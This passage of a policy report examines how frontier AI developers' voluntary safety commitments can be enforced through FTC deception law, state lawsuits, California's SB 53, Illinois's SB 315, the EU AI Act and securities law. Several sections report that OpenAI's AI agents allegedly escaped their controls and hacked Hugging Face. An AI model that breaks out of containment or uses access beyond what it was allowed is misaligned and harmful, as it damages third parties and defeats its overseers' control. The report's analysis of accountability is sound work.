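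Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it another way. Apollo may disclose that OpenAI refused to confirm something, which warns readers. But staff may be reluctant to talk. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees, and CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reported that two of them attributed their dismissal to how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI said they had broken its rules on sensitive information and disputed one employee's account of a climate of fear. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but either version could make other employees more cautious.

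### Testing by governments

Government testers don't depend on a company's fees, and they know things that private evaluators can't easily learn. Anthropic describes giving the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute access to its systems at several stages of development. It values their national security expertise, such as their knowledge of how a real attacker might work. But this testing is voluntary, and neither body can block a release.

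The US executive order of June 2026 asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for testing up to 30 days before release, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models*. The order also states that it does not authorize mandatory licensing or approval. Thirty days is about enough for an AAL-1 assessment of one system but too short for AAL-2. If testers find something alarming in the last week, the company decides whether to delay the release.

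### How a promise acquires legal force

A statute can require a company to do what it has promised. More general laws can penalize it for misleading people about what it does. The table also includes computer-access law, which can apply even if the developer has promised nothing.

| Law | What someone must prove | Use against frontier developers by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission Act | For deception, a claim or omission likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their choices | Investigation and subpoenas; no charges known |
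| State consumer protection law | Usually a misleading or unfair business practice; details vary | Florida, eight other states and California have sued OpenAI |
| California's SB 53 | A failure to publish a framework, comply with it or meet another duty in the law | No known case |
| Illinois's SB 315 | For the audit duty, a failure to have the required audit | None possible yet, since the duty starts in 2028 |
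| EU AI Act | An intentional or negligent breach of the Act, or a refusal to provide required information or access | No known fine |
| US securities law | A false or misleading statement that matters to investors; usually also intent and loss, with easier rules for share offerings | No known case over a safety promise |
| California's computer-access law | Knowing access without permission, and resulting damage or loss | Class action against OpenAI |

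### Deception law and the Federal Trade Commission

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can bring a deception case without proving that a company meant to mislead, and it has used this power against companies that broke privacy promises. In 2011, Facebook, now Meta, settled charges that it had misled users about their privacy, and in 2019 it agreed to pay $5 billion for violating the resulting order. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so the 2019 penalty depended on the earlier order.

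The FTC has begun the first stage of this process with AI developers. It opened an investigation in the summer of 2026, according to CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* reports that in October the agency subpoenaed both companies for documents on security incidents and safeguards and for some marketing materials. Investigators could use these to compare what a company told customers with what it knew.

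It is unclear whether the investigation will lead to charges. When the investigation became public, the FTC had not said whether it had found any violation (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). The agency would also have to connect a safety promise to consumers' choices. People choosing a chatbot may well care whether it is safe for a child, but few have read the company's threshold for cyberattacks.

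### The state lawsuits

Most of the state cases so far concern the consumer chatbot. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman personally in June, seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land (2026). Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October, alleging that it had misled people about ChatGPT's safety, particularly for children. Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?* (2026) reports that the complaints also cite cybersecurity incidents.

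California's suit of 16 November relates much more closely to what the voluntary frameworks cover. Attorney General Rob Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested models under strict controls and constant oversight, while it missed or ignored signs that agents had escaped (CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He is suing under a state law against "unfair" or "fraudulent" business practices and also claims public nuisance. On the first claim, the state can argue that the assurances were likely to deceive the public. The nuisance claim doesn't require a broken promise, but the state must show that OpenAI substantially and unreasonably interfered with the public's rights.

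OpenAI's own reports help the state, because the company has admitted that it should have responded sooner to early signals. But that is not an admission that it lied, and OpenAI can argue that its assurances described controls that existed but failed. Its spokesperson said the suit singled out OpenAI over a problem that every major developer has identified. No court has tested the allegations.

California seeks $2,500 per violation from OpenAI, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). If a court counted only the 80 or so incidents that the state alleges, the total would be about $200,000, a small sum for OpenAI. If it counted every Californian who saw a misleading statement, and a million people had seen one, the total would be $2.5 billion. The state also wants court-ordered safeguards and any profits from the practices it calls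 risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

A lawsuit can also reveal facts that voluntary evaluators never see. The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges OpenAI answered subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", blog posts and redacted messages. A judge can order the company to hand over documents and its executives to testify under oath. California may also have a more direct route through OpenAI's 2025 restructuring agreement with Bonta, which contains binding security commitments, according to Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), citing Politico. To enforce those commitments, Bonta would have to prove a breach, but not that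 anyone was misled.

### Laws that bind companies to their own frameworks

California's SB 53 deals most directly with voluntary promises. It covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework and comply with it, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53* explains. The attorney general could win a case by showing that a company broke its own rule, even if no customer had read it.

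SB 53's weakness is that each company writes its own rules. The law lists the subjects a framework must cover but doesn't say how strict a threshold must be. A company may also change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. An earlier bill would have required developers to determine that a model lacked hazardous capabilities (Lima-Strong, 2025, *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law*), but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024.

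Press accounts of California's suit against OpenAI describe no claim under SB 53, although the law was in force at the time of the breach. This may be because OpenAI's framework contains few rules precise enough for the state to prove that OpenAI broke one. The attorney general's office is preparing for technical cases. Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025) describes the office's plans to hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists".

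Illinois's SB 315 adds an audit requirement from 2028. A missing audit is much easier to prove than an inadequate safeguard, but the quality of the audits will matter more, and that depends on the access and payment issues discussed above.

The EU's Code of Practice helps signatories show that they comply with the AI Act, but breaking the code isn't an offence in itself. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate models and restrict their sale in the EU. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, but it must show that the developer intentionally or negligently broke the Act or withheld required information or access. These powers also cover Meta, which refused to sign the code.

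### Investors and victims

Since Anthropic listed on the stock market, investors can also sue over its safety claims. Those who buy shares in a public offering can generally sue over a materially false statement in the registration documents without proving intent. For most other statements, investors must show that the company knew the statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused them a loss.

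Companies protect themselves by describing their risks, because an investor who has read the warnings would find it harder to claim surprise. Anthropic's prospectus warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and of greater potential for harm from autonomous systems, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. Investors may also lose nothing when a company breaks a safety promise, since an early release could raise the share price until something goes wrong.

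The class action over the Hugging Face breach relies on California's computer-access law rather than on any promise by OpenAI. The legal nonprofit and law firm that filed it argue that the agents' autonomy doesn't excuse the company. Knowledge is difficult to prove because the law covers people who "knowingly" gain access without permission. OpenAI's agents did break in, but the plaintiffs may have to establish that OpenAI itself knew, or that the agents' actions count as its own. If they succeed, developers will have a reason to contain their agents whether or not they have signed any commitment.

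### Would companies respond by promising less?

Deception law gives public pledges some force, but it does little to stop a company from openly abandoning one. It works best when a company makes a precise, false statement about what it already does. A regulator could test OpenAI's 2025 statement about monitoring agents in real time, for example. A promise about the future is harder to enforce, because the company may have meant it at the time and later changed its mind. Anthropic openly withdrew its pledge to pause before breaking it, so a customer who read the new policy could hardly claim to have been misled.

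The worry that large penalties would lead companies to make weaker promises is also reasonable. Suppose again that being trusted is worth $10 million to a company, and that even a careful company has a 5% chance of accidentally breaking a precise promise. If the most it could lose is $1 million, SB 53's maximum penalty for one violation, the expected cost is $50,000 and the promise is still worth making. If a court could order it to pay $300 million, the expected cost is $15 million and the company would do better not to make a precise promise.

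There are some signs of this. Anthropic dropped its pledge less than two months after SB 53 took effect, though it blamed competition, not the law. OpenAI called its new training practices an "aspirational north star", which would be very hard to enforce. It also explains its compliance with California law in a separate document from its Preparedness Framework. Using separate documents could let a company keep its boldest promises out of the text that binds it.

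However, xAI had already made its thresholds optional before California enacted SB 53, so companies had reasons to be vague even without that law. Anthropic and OpenAI also promised embedded evaluators while the FTC was investigating. A company under suspicion may need to make new promises to regain trust, even if those promises expose it to more lawsuits.

The worry is therefore strongest for promises about future restraint, which are the most important ones in the Seoul text. Honest companies have less to fear from precise statements about what they already do, particularly if an auditor has checked them. Legislators can limit the retreat by setting a minimum that a company can't remove by rewriting its policy. Illinois's audit duty does this to some extent, while SB 53 mostly lets each company decide how strict its framework will be.
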